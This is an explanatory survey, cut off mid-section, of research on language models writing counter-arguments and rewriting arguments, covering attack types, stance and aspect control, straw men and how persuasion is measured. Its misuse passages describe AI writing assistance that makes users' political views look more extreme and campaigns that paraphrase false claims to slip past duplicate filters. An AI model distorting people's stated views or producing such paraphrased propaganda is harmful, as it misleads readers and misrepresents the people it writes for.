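# Generating persuasive counter-arguments with language models, and whether rewritten arguments keep their meaning

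## What a counter-argument and a rewrite are, and what each must achieve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a counter-argument to almost any view a person states. They can also rewrite an existing argument to make it more effective. A counter-argument has to oppose the original argument, while a rewrite has to keep what its author meant. Both tasks belong to computational argumentation, a research field that also builds software to find arguments in text and judge their quality.

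### The parts of an argument

By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), an argument is a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. Here is a small one:

> Nuclear power should not be expanded because its waste stays radioactive for thousands of years.

The conclusion comes before "because" and the premise comes after it. The step that explains why long-lived radioactivity counts against building more plants is missing, so the reader has to supply something like "nobody can keep such waste safe for that long". People leave a lot out of everyday arguments, sometimes even the conclusion. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a text arguing that everyone, including murderers, has a right to life and that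 execution violates that right. The conclusion that the death penalty is wrong is clear but unstated.

Two more terms describe this argument. Its stance, the side it takes on the topic, is against. Some researchers use only "for" and "against", but Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Computational Argumentation*, also allow for neutral texts. The argument's aspect is waste. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, use "aspect" to mean the core reason on which an argument rests. Stance and aspect vary independently. One person can oppose nuclear power because of its cost, and another can defend it because it produces so little waste.

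### Opposing the argument

An opponent can attack an argument's conclusion, its premise or the link between them. *Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) includes all three in counter-argument generation, under names from argumentation theory.

| Move | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | The conclusion | Nuclear power should be expanded because it supplies steady electricity with very low carbon emissions. |
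| Undermining | The premise | Most nuclear waste by volume is lightly contaminated clothing and tools, which do not stay dangerous for thousands of years. |
| Undercut | The link | How long the waste stays radioactive matters little once it lies sealed in deep, stable rock. |

The rebuttal doesn't dispute the premise, since a reader can accept that nuclear waste lasts for millennia and still consider the climate more important. The undercut does less, because it only removes a reason not to build a reactor without giving a reason to build one. Both still help the other side, which is the minimum a counter-argument must achieve.

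Schiller and colleagues ask for more. Following earlier work, they take a counter-argument to discuss the same aspect as the original with the stance switched. On that reading the argument from carbon emissions changes the subject, and a proper reply looks more like this:

> Nuclear power should be expanded because its waste is compact enough to seal in deep rock for as long as it stays radioactive.

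They tried their own system on a nearly identical sentence about radioactive waste. One of its replies was that the radioactivity is no problem because it will decay in about 300 years. The reply takes the right stance and addresses the right aspect, but its claim is wrong for spent fuel as a whole, which contains plutonium with a half-life of about 24,000 years. A text can therefore meet the formal definition of a counter-argument and still fail to persuade a reader who knows the subject.

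### Keeping the argument

A rewrite of the original sentence might read:

> We should not build more nuclear power, because the waste it produces will still be radioactive thousands of years from now.

The words are different; the stance, the reason, the fact and the strength of the claim are the same. Compare a version with more punch:

> Nuclear power must be abolished, because its deadly waste will poison the earth for a hundred thousand years.

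This rewrite still opposes nuclear power because of its waste, so it would pass a check of stance and aspect. But the author opposed only expansion, and the rewrite makes them appear to demand the closure of every plant. It also changes "radioactive" to "deadly", a property of the waste to a prediction of harm, and thousands of years to a hundred thousand. The last figure may be defensible for some of the waste, but the author didn't give it. Keeping the stance is only the minimum for a rewrite, though reversing it is a large part of producing a counter-argument. To check whether a rewrite keeps the rest of the meaning, researchers use human judges, computed scores of semantic similarity (how close two texts are in content) and tests of entailment (whether one text, if true, makes the other true).

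Asking a model to make an argument stronger raises a harder problem, because some improvements change what the argument's author has to defend, not just the wording. The weakest point of the nuclear sentence is the link that its author left out. A model could supply that link by adding "and no country can guarantee safe storage for that long". This would improve the argument, but it would also add a claim that the author never made and may not believe.

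### How a language model writes, and two ways to steer it

A language model is a statistical model of text. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Schiller and colleagues write this probability as $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. This procedure alone does not ensure that the output is true, or that it keeps the meaning of a text the user supplies.

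Prompting guides a model with a written instruction and doesn't change its weights. The instruction comes before the answer in the text, so it changes the probability of every word that follows. In their prompts, Verma and colleagues asked for an argument of about 120 words against a given opinion, and supplied the opinion, some passages of evidence and a description of the style. A prompt can also include a few worked examples, and Chen and colleagues tested models with and without them.

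Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the desired output. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on 70,000 pairs of texts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Each pair consisted of a political post and a reply that had persuaded the poster. AI companies also fine-tune their models before release to shape how they behave, a step called post-training (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). Post-training is a large part of why current chatbots follow plain instructions.

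A model can fail at either task. When Verma and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that is now long out of date, to attack an opinion, it argued in favour of the opinion about 10% of the time. That mistake is easy to see. A rewrite that changes "should not be expanded" to "must be abolished" is harder to catch because it looks like a successful rewrite.

### Good reasoning, high ratings and changed minds

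If a model's counter-argument takes the right side and gets its facts right, people may call it persuasive because it reasons well, because readers rate it as convincing, or because it changed a reader's mind. Studies often treat these standards as the same, but the evidence suggests that an argument can meet one without meeting another.

In the taxonomy that Wachsmuth and colleagues assembled in 2017, an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable to a rational audience, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for it. The nuclear sentence does well on acceptability and relevance but badly on sufficiency, because it mentions only one drawback and leaves out storage and the drawbacks of coal and gas, which is not enough to settle an energy policy. The taxonomy also covers effectiveness, the power to persuade a target audience, and reasonableness, the contribution an argument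 makes to resolving a disagreement. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to compare pairs of arguments by the same three standards.

Expert ratings of an argument's effectiveness can be confused with evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate 320 arguments on effectiveness and 14 other dimensions, but a rating of effectiveness is only an expert's opinion that a text would persuade people. The philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca had already asked whether a strong argument is one that wins its audience over or one that ought to. Persuasion is also not the only purpose of arguing. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) point to work that judges arguments by whether they help people agree or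 deliberate, and they count the subjectivity of all such judgements among the field's main obstacles.

Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing people say a text is. It is easy to collect, but it also reflects their judgements of the text's reasoning. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), a study of AI-assisted replies to vaccine-sceptical posts, measured perceived effectiveness as the average of eight ratings. Four concern impact, such as "persuasive" and "convincing", and four concern whether the message is reasonable, logical, rational and true to life. The eight ratings were closely correlated (a reliability of 0.91), which is the usual justification for averaging them. The correlation may also mean that people who find a message convincing call it logical without much thought.

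However, readers don't always prefer the counter-arguments that score highest on quality. Among the systems that Verma and colleagues compared, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on argument quality, but readers usually preferred the counter-arguments that people had written. Readers' preferences also show only what they think of a text, not whether it persuaded them.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses a definition of attitude change from social psychology, which is a change in the direction or strength of a person's evaluation of something. If someone rates their opposition to nuclear power at 80 out of 100, reads a counter-argument and then rates it at 74, their attitude has changed in strength but not in direction. Researchers need a comparison group that did not read the text to know that it caused the shift, and they have to ask again weeks later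 to know whether the shift lasts.

Whether good reasoning predicts changed minds is largely an empirical question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the answer depends on the topic, how entrenched the belief is and how much people trust whoever is arguing. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) tested one version of this question on 384 cases from ChangeMyView. The method computes an argument's strength from the pattern of support and attack around it, then uses that strength to identify the cases in which someone was convinced. Its best AUC was 0.56, meaning that, given one case of each kind, it ranked the convincing one higher 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result shows that such a score cannot replace asking readers what they now think. It does not show that reasoning is irrelevant, because the score measures one formal notion of strength and not everything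 a logician means by a good argument.

Ratings look like a better guide, but a correlation between ratings and persuasion across people doesn't show which of two rewrites works better. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude. Part of that may be people approving of messages they already agreed with. Imagine that three people read version A, rate it 5, 6 and 7, and shift their views by 1, 2 and 3 points. Three others read version B, rate it 4, 5 and 6, and shift by 2, 3 and 4 points. Across all six readers, ratings and shifts correlate at 0.45, slightly above the published figure. Yet B shifts views further on average (3 points against 2) despite its lower average rating (5 against 6).

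Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments in which models try to persuade people. They treat shifts in belief, attitude or behaviour as direct evidence and ratings as a proxy, and they warn that a message can be rated very persuasive without changing the reader's own stance. Using a language model as the rater doesn't solve this problem. In one study they cite, the models' scores correlated poorly with the shifts in people's attitudes.

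### What people use these methods for

Drafting counter-arguments is an old debating exercise, and Schiller and colleagues also value it for feedback and critical thinking. In their 2024 paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues hope that argument can be taught individually on a mass scale. Models can also correct falsehoods. The survey by Noels and colleagues describes an experiment in which a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth. Rewriting can help people who have a fair case but express it badly. In another experiment from the survey, evaluators were more likely to offer compensation after ChatGPT had edited a consumer's complaint to make it clearer and more professional.

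The same abilities can be used for covert influence. Of the people who read an article GPT-3 had written to support a propaganda thesis, 43.5% agreed with the thesis, compared with 24.4% of people who had read nothing. Even a rewrite that perfectly preserves meaning can do harm. Noels and colleagues describe how a campaign can paraphrase one false claim in many ways, so that filters for duplicate text miss the copies while repetition makes the claim seem truer. Simon distinguishes morally between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. He also doubts that the effects found in experiments will fully carry over to real campaigns, because researchers pay participants for their attention, while a campaign has to attract it.

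A model can misstate what people think without any such campaign. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version from the writer's paragraph, their bullet points or only a numerical rating of their agreement, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed the text in only 23% of cases, and in 63.0% they preferred the AI version to their own. Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI-assisted text made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Röttger and colleagues call such differences distortion. Most of the writers said they did not want AI to make their political stance look more extreme.

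## Choosing which part of an argument to attack

The three kinds of attack require different things from a critic. To rebut the conclusion of the nuclear sentence, the critic needs a case for expansion strong enough to outweigh the problem of waste. To undermine the premise, the critic needs contrary facts, but the facts here support the author. The point about contaminated clothing and tools narrows the premise without refuting it.

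To undercut the link, the critic first has to work out which step the author skipped. If the author had stated that nobody can keep the waste safe for so long, that step would have been a premise, and the reply about deep, stable rock would have been undermining. Whether a reply counts as undercutting or undermining therefore depends partly on how much the author leaves out. For this sentence, an undercut is probably the best choice, since the premise is true and the missing step is the weakest part of the argument.

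Software that generates counter-arguments also has to choose which part of an argument to attack. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tried several ways of building that choice into their systems. Their models were tiny by today's standards, so the scores below are outdated, but the same design decisions still come up whenever someone asks a chatbot for a counter-argument.

### The same aspect with the opposite stance

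Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018), in *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*, searched for existing counter-arguments instead of generating new ones, because they thought people still wrote better ones than machines did. They proposed that the best counter-argument addresses the same aspect as the original but takes the opposite stance, a rule Schiller and colleagues later used. They did not try to predict which part of an argument a good reply would attack. In one pair from their data, the original argument is that owning guns lets families protect themselves at home. The counter-argument, also about burglary, is that no amount of property is worth a human life, and that burglars who expect armed homeowners may bring weapons of their own.

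The data came from idebate.org, a debating site whose contributors attach a direct counter to almost every point. Wachsmuth and colleagues collected 6,753 such pairs from 1,069 debates, treated the attached counter as the right answer and tested whether a formula could pick it out of a pool. For each candidate the formula uses its similarity to the original's conclusion, $s_c$, and to the original's premises, $s_p$. The version that did best in five of their eight tasks computes

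$$0.9\,(s_c + s_p) - 0.1\,\max(s_c, s_p)$$

once from shared words and once from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what words mean, and adds the two results. A candidate with similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.85, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.81. The subtraction slightly favours a text that touches on both parts of the argument over one that closely echoes a single part.

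The best version of the method found the counter-argument attached to a given argument 60.3% of the time when choosing among the arguments on the opposing side of the same debate (7.6 on average), compared with 13.1% for random guessing. When choosing from all 2,801 arguments in the test set, it found the counter-argument 32.4% of the time. Accuracy on this harder task ranged from 12.1% for debates about free speech to 46.7% for debates about sport, where few other topics resemble one such as banning boxing.

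This is good evidence that counters share aspects with their targets, but much weaker evidence about stance. In the 60.3% test, every candidate already opposed the original, and the version that got this score measured only similarity, with nothing subtracted. Where the subtraction did help, it added at most 2.2 percentage points on the data used for tuning. The subtraction also can't detect which side a text is on, since "the waste can be stored safely" and "the waste cannot be stored safely" share nearly all their words. Wachsmuth and colleagues had tried to detect opposition from positive and negative wording and found almost no correlation. *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity* (2023) later gave better support for the subtracted part. It trained a neural model to represent both similarity and dissimilarity, and found dissimilarity essential for retrieving the best counter.

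Wachsmuth and colleagues accept that their rule will miss some good counters. The carbon-emissions reply to the nuclear sentence would be one of them.

### Finding the weakest premise

A longer argument has more premises to attack. The author might add, for example, that reactors cost too much and take too long to build. *Argument Undermining* (Alshomary, Syed and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that ranks an argument's premises by weakness and writes an attack on the weakest ones.

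To train it, they took examples of weak premises from ChangeMyView, where people often quote the sentence they want to dispute. They treated a post's title as the conclusion, its sentences as premises, any quoted sentence as a weak premise, and the text under the quotation as the counter-argument. This gave them 111,900 examples.

For the ranking they used BERT, a small language model that researchers mostly use to classify text. It reads each premise together with the conclusion and produces a weakness score $\hat{y}_i$. A formula then turns the scores of all $n$ premises into shares that add up to one:

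$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\hat{y}_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\hat{y}_j)}$$

Training raises the shares of the quoted premises, so the model learns to compare premises within one argument instead of judging each alone. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's first GPT model, which has 110 million weights, writes the counter-argument. The words of the weak premise are marked in its input, and it was also trained to tell a real counter-argument from an irrelevant sentence.

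The ranker put a quoted sentence first in 50.6% of cases, compared with 48.7% for an earlier classifier and 42.5% for random choice, so most of its accuracy comes from how many sentences people quote. The labels are also rough. People may quote a sentence because it is false, central or annoying, and a false sentence that nobody quoted is labelled strong.

To test the writing separately, Alshomary and colleagues gave the model the sentences that people had actually quoted. Three annotators compared its counters with those of a similar model trained to counter posts without any information about weak premises. By majority vote, they found the targeted counter more relevant to the premise in 28 of 50 cases (56%), and more suitable as a counter also in 28. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the targeted model would occur about one time in four.

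The full system did better against a 2019 system by Xinyu Hua and Lu Wang that writes rebuttals from retrieved material. On a scale of 1 to 5, annotators gave it 2.65 for correctness, which covered both relevance and disagreement, and gave the older system 1.81. An automatic measure of word overlap with human replies favored the older system, which scored 30.2 to the new system's 23.4. The human ratings deserve more trust, but they don't isolate the effect of targeting, because only the new system started from a pretrained language model. Its 2.65 is also below the middle of the scale. In one example, a post defended income inequality partly on the ground that being poor does not entitle anyone to the money of the rich. The system made a sensible choice in targeting that premise, but its reply included the incoherent claim that "if you are poor but poor you have no incentive to live".

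Whether the weakest premise is the right target depends on how the premises support the conclusion. In an argument against nuclear power, "the waste lasts for thousands of years" and "nobody can store it safely for that long" only support the conclusion together, so refuting either one is enough to defeat both. Waste, cost and building time, however, are separate reasons to oppose nuclear power. Refuting the weakest leaves the other two, and a reader who cares most about one of those, such as cost, has no reason to change their mind. Quotations in ChangeMyView replies show which sentence someone responded to, but not how much of the argument depended on it.

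### Opposing a conclusion the author left out

In *Conclusion-based Counter-Argument Generation*, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2023) returned to attacking the conclusion, which they describe as the most common target in real debates. But people often don't state their conclusion. The body of a ChangeMyView post might describe cramped farms and early slaughter, while the claim that buying meat encourages animal abuse appears only in the title. Alshomary and Wachsmuth removed the titles, so their system had to infer each post's conclusion from its body.

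Their more successful design works in three steps:

1. The system reads the premises and writes a conclusion followed by a counter, as one continuous text. The model is BART, a network that reads a whole input before it writes, and it learned both tasks together from posts, their titles and a highly rated comment.
2. It repeats this to get a varied set of candidates. Software picks out concepts from the premises that have Wikipedia entries, and the system starts each conclusion from a different concept. For the nuclear argument, one conclusion might start from waste and another from radioactivity.
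3. A separate classifier checks each sentence of a counter against the conclusion that came with it, and the system keeps the counter that opposes its conclusion most.

The classifier learned from 95,600 pairs of claims on Kialo, a debating site that records whether one claim supports or opposes another. For a sentence $s_i$ and a conclusion $c$, it gives a label and a probability, and the score is

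$$\text{cont}(s_i, c) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{con}} & \text{if the label is "con"} \\ -p_{\text{pro}} & \text{if the label is "pro"} \end{cases}$$

A counter's score is the average of its sentence scores and lies between −1 and 1. For example, a reply to the nuclear argument might have two opposing sentences, scored 0.8 and 0.9, and a concession that the waste is a serious problem, scored −0.7. Its average is 0.33. A blunter reply with two sentences, scored 0.7 and 0.6, averages 0.65 and ranks higher. The method keeps a counter opposed to the original argument, but it also penalises any sentence that grants the author a point or restates the author's view.

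Alshomary and Wachsmuth compared the design with several alternatives, including BART without the conclusion, a pipeline that inferred the conclusion with a separately trained model, and a version with separate writing components for the conclusion and the counter. Three annotators ranked four counters to each of 100 arguments from best (1) to worst (4).

| System | Stance score | Contrastiveness | Mean rank by people |
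|---|---|---|---|
| BART without the conclusion | 0.814 | 0.447 | 2.54 |
| Pipeline with stance ranking | 0.852 | 0.615 | 2.31 |
| Conclusion and counter as one text, with stance ranking | 0.889 | 0.661 | 2.26 |
| Two writing components, with stance ranking | 0.825 | 0.652 | 2.72 |
| BART with the author's own title | 0.773 | 0.584 | not ranked |

The stance score comes from an outside tool and measures how far apart the counter's and the real conclusion's stances are on their shared subject. Contrastiveness comes from the same classifier that some systems used to pick their winning counters, so those systems had an advantage on it. The two measures give conflicting results for BART with the author's title, which scores worst on one and better than plain BART on the other.

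Most of the improvement seems to come from the ranking step. Writing the conclusion and counter-argument together without that step raised contrastiveness only from 0.447 to 0.480. Human annotators also rated the simple pipeline almost as highly as the joint model once the pipeline included the ranking step. Even the best system did only modestly better than 2.5, the average rank expected if all four systems were equally good, and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

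Two other annotators rated, from 1 to 3, whether each inferred conclusion followed from the post. The posts' real titles scored 2.39, compared with 2.03 for conclusions from the version with two writing components, 1.91 for the joint model's and 1.42 for the pipeline's. The version with two writing components still ranked last for its counter-arguments, so inferring a better conclusion did not guarantee a better counter-argument.

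One post argued that an artificial general intelligence would not need to be conscious to outperform people. The joint model inferred that "Scientific law is the only thing that can make AGI generally intelligent". The author had mentioned the laws of physics but had not claimed this. Alshomary and Wachsmuth present the example as a success because the counter raised a relevant difficulty, that nobody knows what makes people intelligent. If the counter had happened to be less relevant, the system would have argued against a view the author did not hold.

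### Models that took the author's side

A stance check was useful because language models at the time did not reliably disagree when the task required it. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Argue with Me Tersely*, studied the simplest form of the task, where the system answers one sentence with one sentence. They hired 24 annotators with debating experience to pick direct replies out of ChangeMyView threads, which produced 31,197 pairs.

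Their system is built on LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and uses instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on written instructions paired with good responses. Many of the instructions concerned argument, such as pointing out a logical error. When the system writes a reply, separate prompts direct it to look for a factual error, a logical fallacy or confirmation bias in the original argument. A BERT filter then picks the best of the resulting sentences, so the system chooses which weakness to attack only after writing the candidate replies.

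Lin and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning tended to extend the argument they were supposed to oppose. This is consistent with their training, which only teaches them to continue text, since people usually follow a claim with more support for it. In one test, the writer of the original sentence doubted the point of investing in the white working class, "let alone" in communities of colour in inner cities. Plain LLaMA repeated the last part, starting from "Let alone". Alpaca-LoRA, the same model with general instruction tuning, restated the original almost word for word. The full system's reply was that the struggles of the upper middle class were no excuse for refusing to invest.

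ChatGPT scored the outputs from 0 to 100, half for opposing stance and half for whether the argument made sense. Plain LLaMA got 35.0, Alpaca-LoRA 46.8 and the full system 50.5. When five people judged these three systems' outputs, they put the full system first 62% of the time, Alpaca-LoRA 27% and LLaMA 10%. Instruction tuning explains much of the gap but not all differences between models, since GPT-3, which is 25 times larger, scored 45.9 without it, close to Alpaca-LoRA.

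Post-training has made most of these methods unnecessary with current chatbots. In a single prompt, a user can ask a model to state the unwritten conclusion, list the premises, identify the one the case depends on most and draft a reply to it. The model will normally argue the side it was given, in sentences that make sense. A user who writes only "argue against this" still leaves the choice of target to the model, and the reply can only be as fair as the model's reading of the original.

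### Attacking something the author didn't say

A counter-argument fails as a reply if it misstates its target. Consider this answer to the nuclear sentence:

> Closing every nuclear plant would force the country back to coal.

The counter-argument may be true, and it favours nuclear power, so it would pass a stance check. But it opposes "must be abolished", the same exaggeration that spoiled the rewrite, rather than what the author wrote. Ranking by stance cannot catch this, because a system that infers an exaggerated conclusion in the first step will then select whichever counter-argument best opposes the exaggeration.

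*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026, *Argumentation*) describes three forms of straw man that Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish: distorting what someone said, inventing a view for them, and answering only the weakest of their arguments. The last form, the "weak man", is uncomfortably close to the method of attacking the weakest premise. A critic avoids it by claiming only that one reason fails, not that the whole case does.

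Misrepresenting an argument might still help persuade an audience. Younis tested this in three preregistered experiments with 200 participants each. People read six short exchanges about which of two charities should get a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them or did not restate them, before arguing for the other charity. That final argument was the same in all three versions. Every participant saw all three kinds of response, on different topics. In a separate test, 81 people had rated the accurate restatements 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy and the distorted ones 2.54, so readers could generally see the distortion.

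In the first experiment, misrepresenting the opponent lowered the speaker's trustworthiness by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale compared with accurate restatement, and by 0.35 compared with no restatement. In the second, it made the response seem less reasonable, by 0.74 and 0.67 points in the same two comparisons. Accurate restatement had no detectable benefit over no restatement, contrary to Younis's prediction for trustworthiness.

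The third experiment found no significant effect on persuasion. Participants agreed with speaker B about equally in all three conditions and were about equally inclined to choose B's charity. Younis suggests that they judged the case for the charity separately from the speaker's manners, which is plausible because the case was the same in every condition. The result doesn't rule out a small penalty for misrepresentation. Accurate restatement scored 0.15 points higher than misrepresentation on the agreement scale, with a standard error of 0.10, so a true difference of about a third of a point would fit the data. Two of the three questions on that scale also asked how persuasive the speaker was, so it partly measures perceived persuasiveness. The choice of charity comes closer to measuring the reader's own position, and it showed no significant difference either.

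Earlier experiments that Younis reviews gave mixed results. In a 2009 study by George Bizer and colleagues, a straw man helped a political candidate when readers believed the election was in a distant state, but not when they believed it was in their own. Jennifer Schumann and colleagues found that straw men reduced agreement with the speaker. A distortion may work best on people who read less closely, and Younis's participants had speaker A's words just above the reply. Someone who reads a chatbot's counter-argument without the original beside it is less likely to notice a distortion.

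In the experiments, participants also watched two strangers disagree, whereas on ChangeMyView the reader of a counter-argument is usually the author of the post it answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends restating an opponent's view so clearly and fairly that the opponent would accept it, on the theory that people listen better once they feel understood. Younis did not test that theory. Speaker B also never answered the arguments after restating them. In earlier research on one-sided and two-sided messages, mentioning opposing arguments without answering them did not affect credibility or persuasion on non-commercial topics, while mentioning and refuting them improved both. An accurate restatement may therefore help more in a real counter-argument, where a rebuttal follows it.

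## Steering an argument by stance and aspect

Once a critic has picked a target, the reply still has to take the right side and stay on the right point. Early language models did neither reliably. Users could choose a topic but had little control over the stance the text took or the aspect of the topic it discussed. In 2020, Schiller and colleagues addressed this by putting a short label with the stance and aspect in front of the text during training. Users of current chatbots give the same information as an ordinary instruction, which works better but still fails in some of the same ways.

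### Labels that a model learns to follow

The label, or control code, names a topic, a stance and an aspect. Given "Nuclear Energy CON cancer", the model should produce a claim such as "People who live near nuclear plants get cancer more often."

A model needs many labelled sentences to learn such codes, so Schiller and colleagues used software for most of the labelling. They gathered up to 1.5 million documents on each of eight topics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and did the same with Reddit comments. An existing classifier removed sentences that were not arguments and labelled the rest as for or against. A new classifier then labelled each argument's aspects. The researchers combined sentences with the same topic, stance and aspect into one training document and put the code at the start of every stretch of text. For each source, they fine-tuned CTRL, a 2019 language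 model that already accepted simpler labels, on up to 1.6 million sentences.

Finding the aspects was the hardest part, because no rule of grammar picks out the core reason behind an argument. When two experts marked aspects freely in 800 arguments, their agreement was only 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Schiller and colleagues then had eight crowd workers choose aspects for each argument from a ranked list of candidate phrases. The workers' pooled answers agreed with those of three experts at 0.67. This produced 5,032 arguments with labelled aspects. For nuclear energy, the most common aspects were cost, accident, waste, risk and "dangerous".

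A BERT model trained on this set scored an F1 of 0.71 on two topics that were not in its training data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A smaller, faster version that scored 0.70 classified the millions of web sentences.

With a control code $c$, the probability of each token becomes

$$p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

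so every word depends on the code as well as on the text so far. Suppose a sentence begins "The waste from a reactor". In the training documents for nuclear energy, PRO and waste, such sentences might often go on to mention recycling or small volumes. In the CON documents they would more often go on to leaks. Training fits the weights to both patterns, and the same opening then continues differently under each code. The code only shifts the odds, however, and nothing checks the finished sentence against it.

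A counter-argument keeps the aspect of the original argument and flips its stance. Schiller and colleagues wrote a test sentence about radioactive waste that also mentioned pollution of the environment. Their detector found three aspects in the sentence, and the system generated a PRO reply for each.

- For "waste", the reply was that only spent fuel rods are left over, and that these are not very radioactive and can be reprocessed.
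- For "radioactive", it was the claim about decay within 300 years.
- For "environment", it was an unfinished sentence about waste being stored safely and kept away from people for thousands of years.

All three replies fit their codes, but spent fuel is intensely radioactive when it leaves a reactor, so the first is false.

The generator also never receives the argument it is answering. It gets only the topic, stance and aspect, which don't specify whether the author opposed new plants or all plants. Its replies can be about the same subject as the original, but they can't respond to the author's specific claim.

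### How far to trust the scores

Schiller and colleagues generated 7,991 arguments and searched each for the requested aspect or a synonym. They found it in 79% of outputs from the Reddit model and 74% from the Common Crawl model, but in only 8% from a comparison model trained on sentences that had not been sorted by aspect. The gap shows that a model has to learn what the codes mean, but the comparison model was a weak baseline, because its training data contained no codes and 79% of the aspects in that data occurred in only one argument. Searching for words is also a rough test, since a sentence can mention waste when its real objection is cost.

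The stance results are weaker evidence because the classifier that labelled the training data also scored the outputs. Their F1 scores were between 0.78 and 0.83, and the classifier labelled 13.8% of the Reddit model's outputs and 15.6% of the Common Crawl model's as non-arguments. The classifier's own F1 for telling pro from con was 0.77, so if a generator had learned the classifier's errors, repeating them would count as correct.

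In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they trained a new stance classifier only on generated arguments and tested it on human-labelled sentences. It scored 0.64, compared with 0.70 for a classifier trained on human-labelled sentences about the same topics. The codes evidently carry information about stance, along with a good deal of noise.

To measure quality, Schiller and colleagues used a model that predicts whether people would recommend an argument for use in a speech. It rated the Common Crawl outputs at 0.76 on average and a set of human arguments at 0.75. But its predictions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.52, and it gave high scores to flawed arguments. The paper prints each model's top-scoring output for each topic, 16 in all, and on a plain reading four argue for the wrong side. Asked to support the death penalty, the Reddit model wrote that only abolition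 can ensure that no innocent person is executed, which scored 0.95. Asked to support gun control, the Common Crawl model wrote that defensive gun use prevents more than 80% of violent gun crime, which scored 0.96. An argument against abortion scored 0.99 though it included the claims that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer by half and causes schizophrenia, neither of which medical research supports.

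These 16 are not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate, but they show that the quality score did not protect against false claims or reversed stances. The counter-arguments were tested even less, on only two hand-written inputs, one about nuclear energy and one about school uniforms. Nobody measured whether any of the text changed a reader's view.

### Adding a pattern of reasoning

Stance and aspect don't specify how an argument gets from its reason to its conclusion. Two people can oppose the death penalty on grounds of human rights, one by appealing to a principle and the other by citing an authority. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued 60 of these patterns of reasoning, which he called argument schemes. *ArgU* (Saha and Srihari, 2023) adds the scheme to what a control code can specify.

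The system takes a topic, a few short facts, and codes for stance and argument scheme. One version first writes a template with slots and then fills them in. Given facts about human rights and mandatory death sentences and a code for arguing from a principle, the system wrote that a mandatory death sentence violates international human rights law. With the stance flipped, it wrote that such a sentence does not violate human rights. With the code for an appeal to authority, it wrote that human rights advocates have long called for abolition. That is true, but the input contained nothing about what advocates say, so requesting an appeal to authority can lead a model to add an authority that was not in its input.

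Saha and Srihari assembled 69,428 training arguments, mostly from Schiller and colleagues' collection, and again relied on software for most of the labels. A human evaluator agreed with 73% of the scheme labels in a sample of 200. The same evaluator had matched the existing labels on only 53% of 30 practice arguments, which suggests that people also find schemes hard to tell apart.

Two people then judged 50 outputs from each version of the system. With both codes, the stance was right in 78% to 80% of outputs and the scheme in 83%. The stance was right in 65% without the stance code, and the scheme was right in 79% without the scheme code, presumably because the facts often suit a particular scheme. On this evidence, the stance code made a real difference, but the scheme code improved only about two outputs in 50.

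The system had particular trouble with negation. It was given facts about reproductive rights and about stopping people from having abortions, and was supposed to write one argument for abortion and one against. It wrote that banning abortion is an important step towards reproductive rights when arguing for abortion, and that a ban does nothing to advance them when arguing against it, so the two stances were swapped. Saha and Srihari suspect that the model had learned to associate negation with opposition and failed to account for the word "stop".

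### Asking a current model to take a side

With a current chatbot, the user replaces the code with a sentence such as "argue that nuclear power should be expanded, and focus on waste". Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether models take the requested side, reported in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they prompted six models to write essays, speeches, letters and other texts on 107 policy proposals. They requested some texts on why a proposal was a good idea, some on why it was a bad idea, and some without specifying either. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify which side each text favoured.

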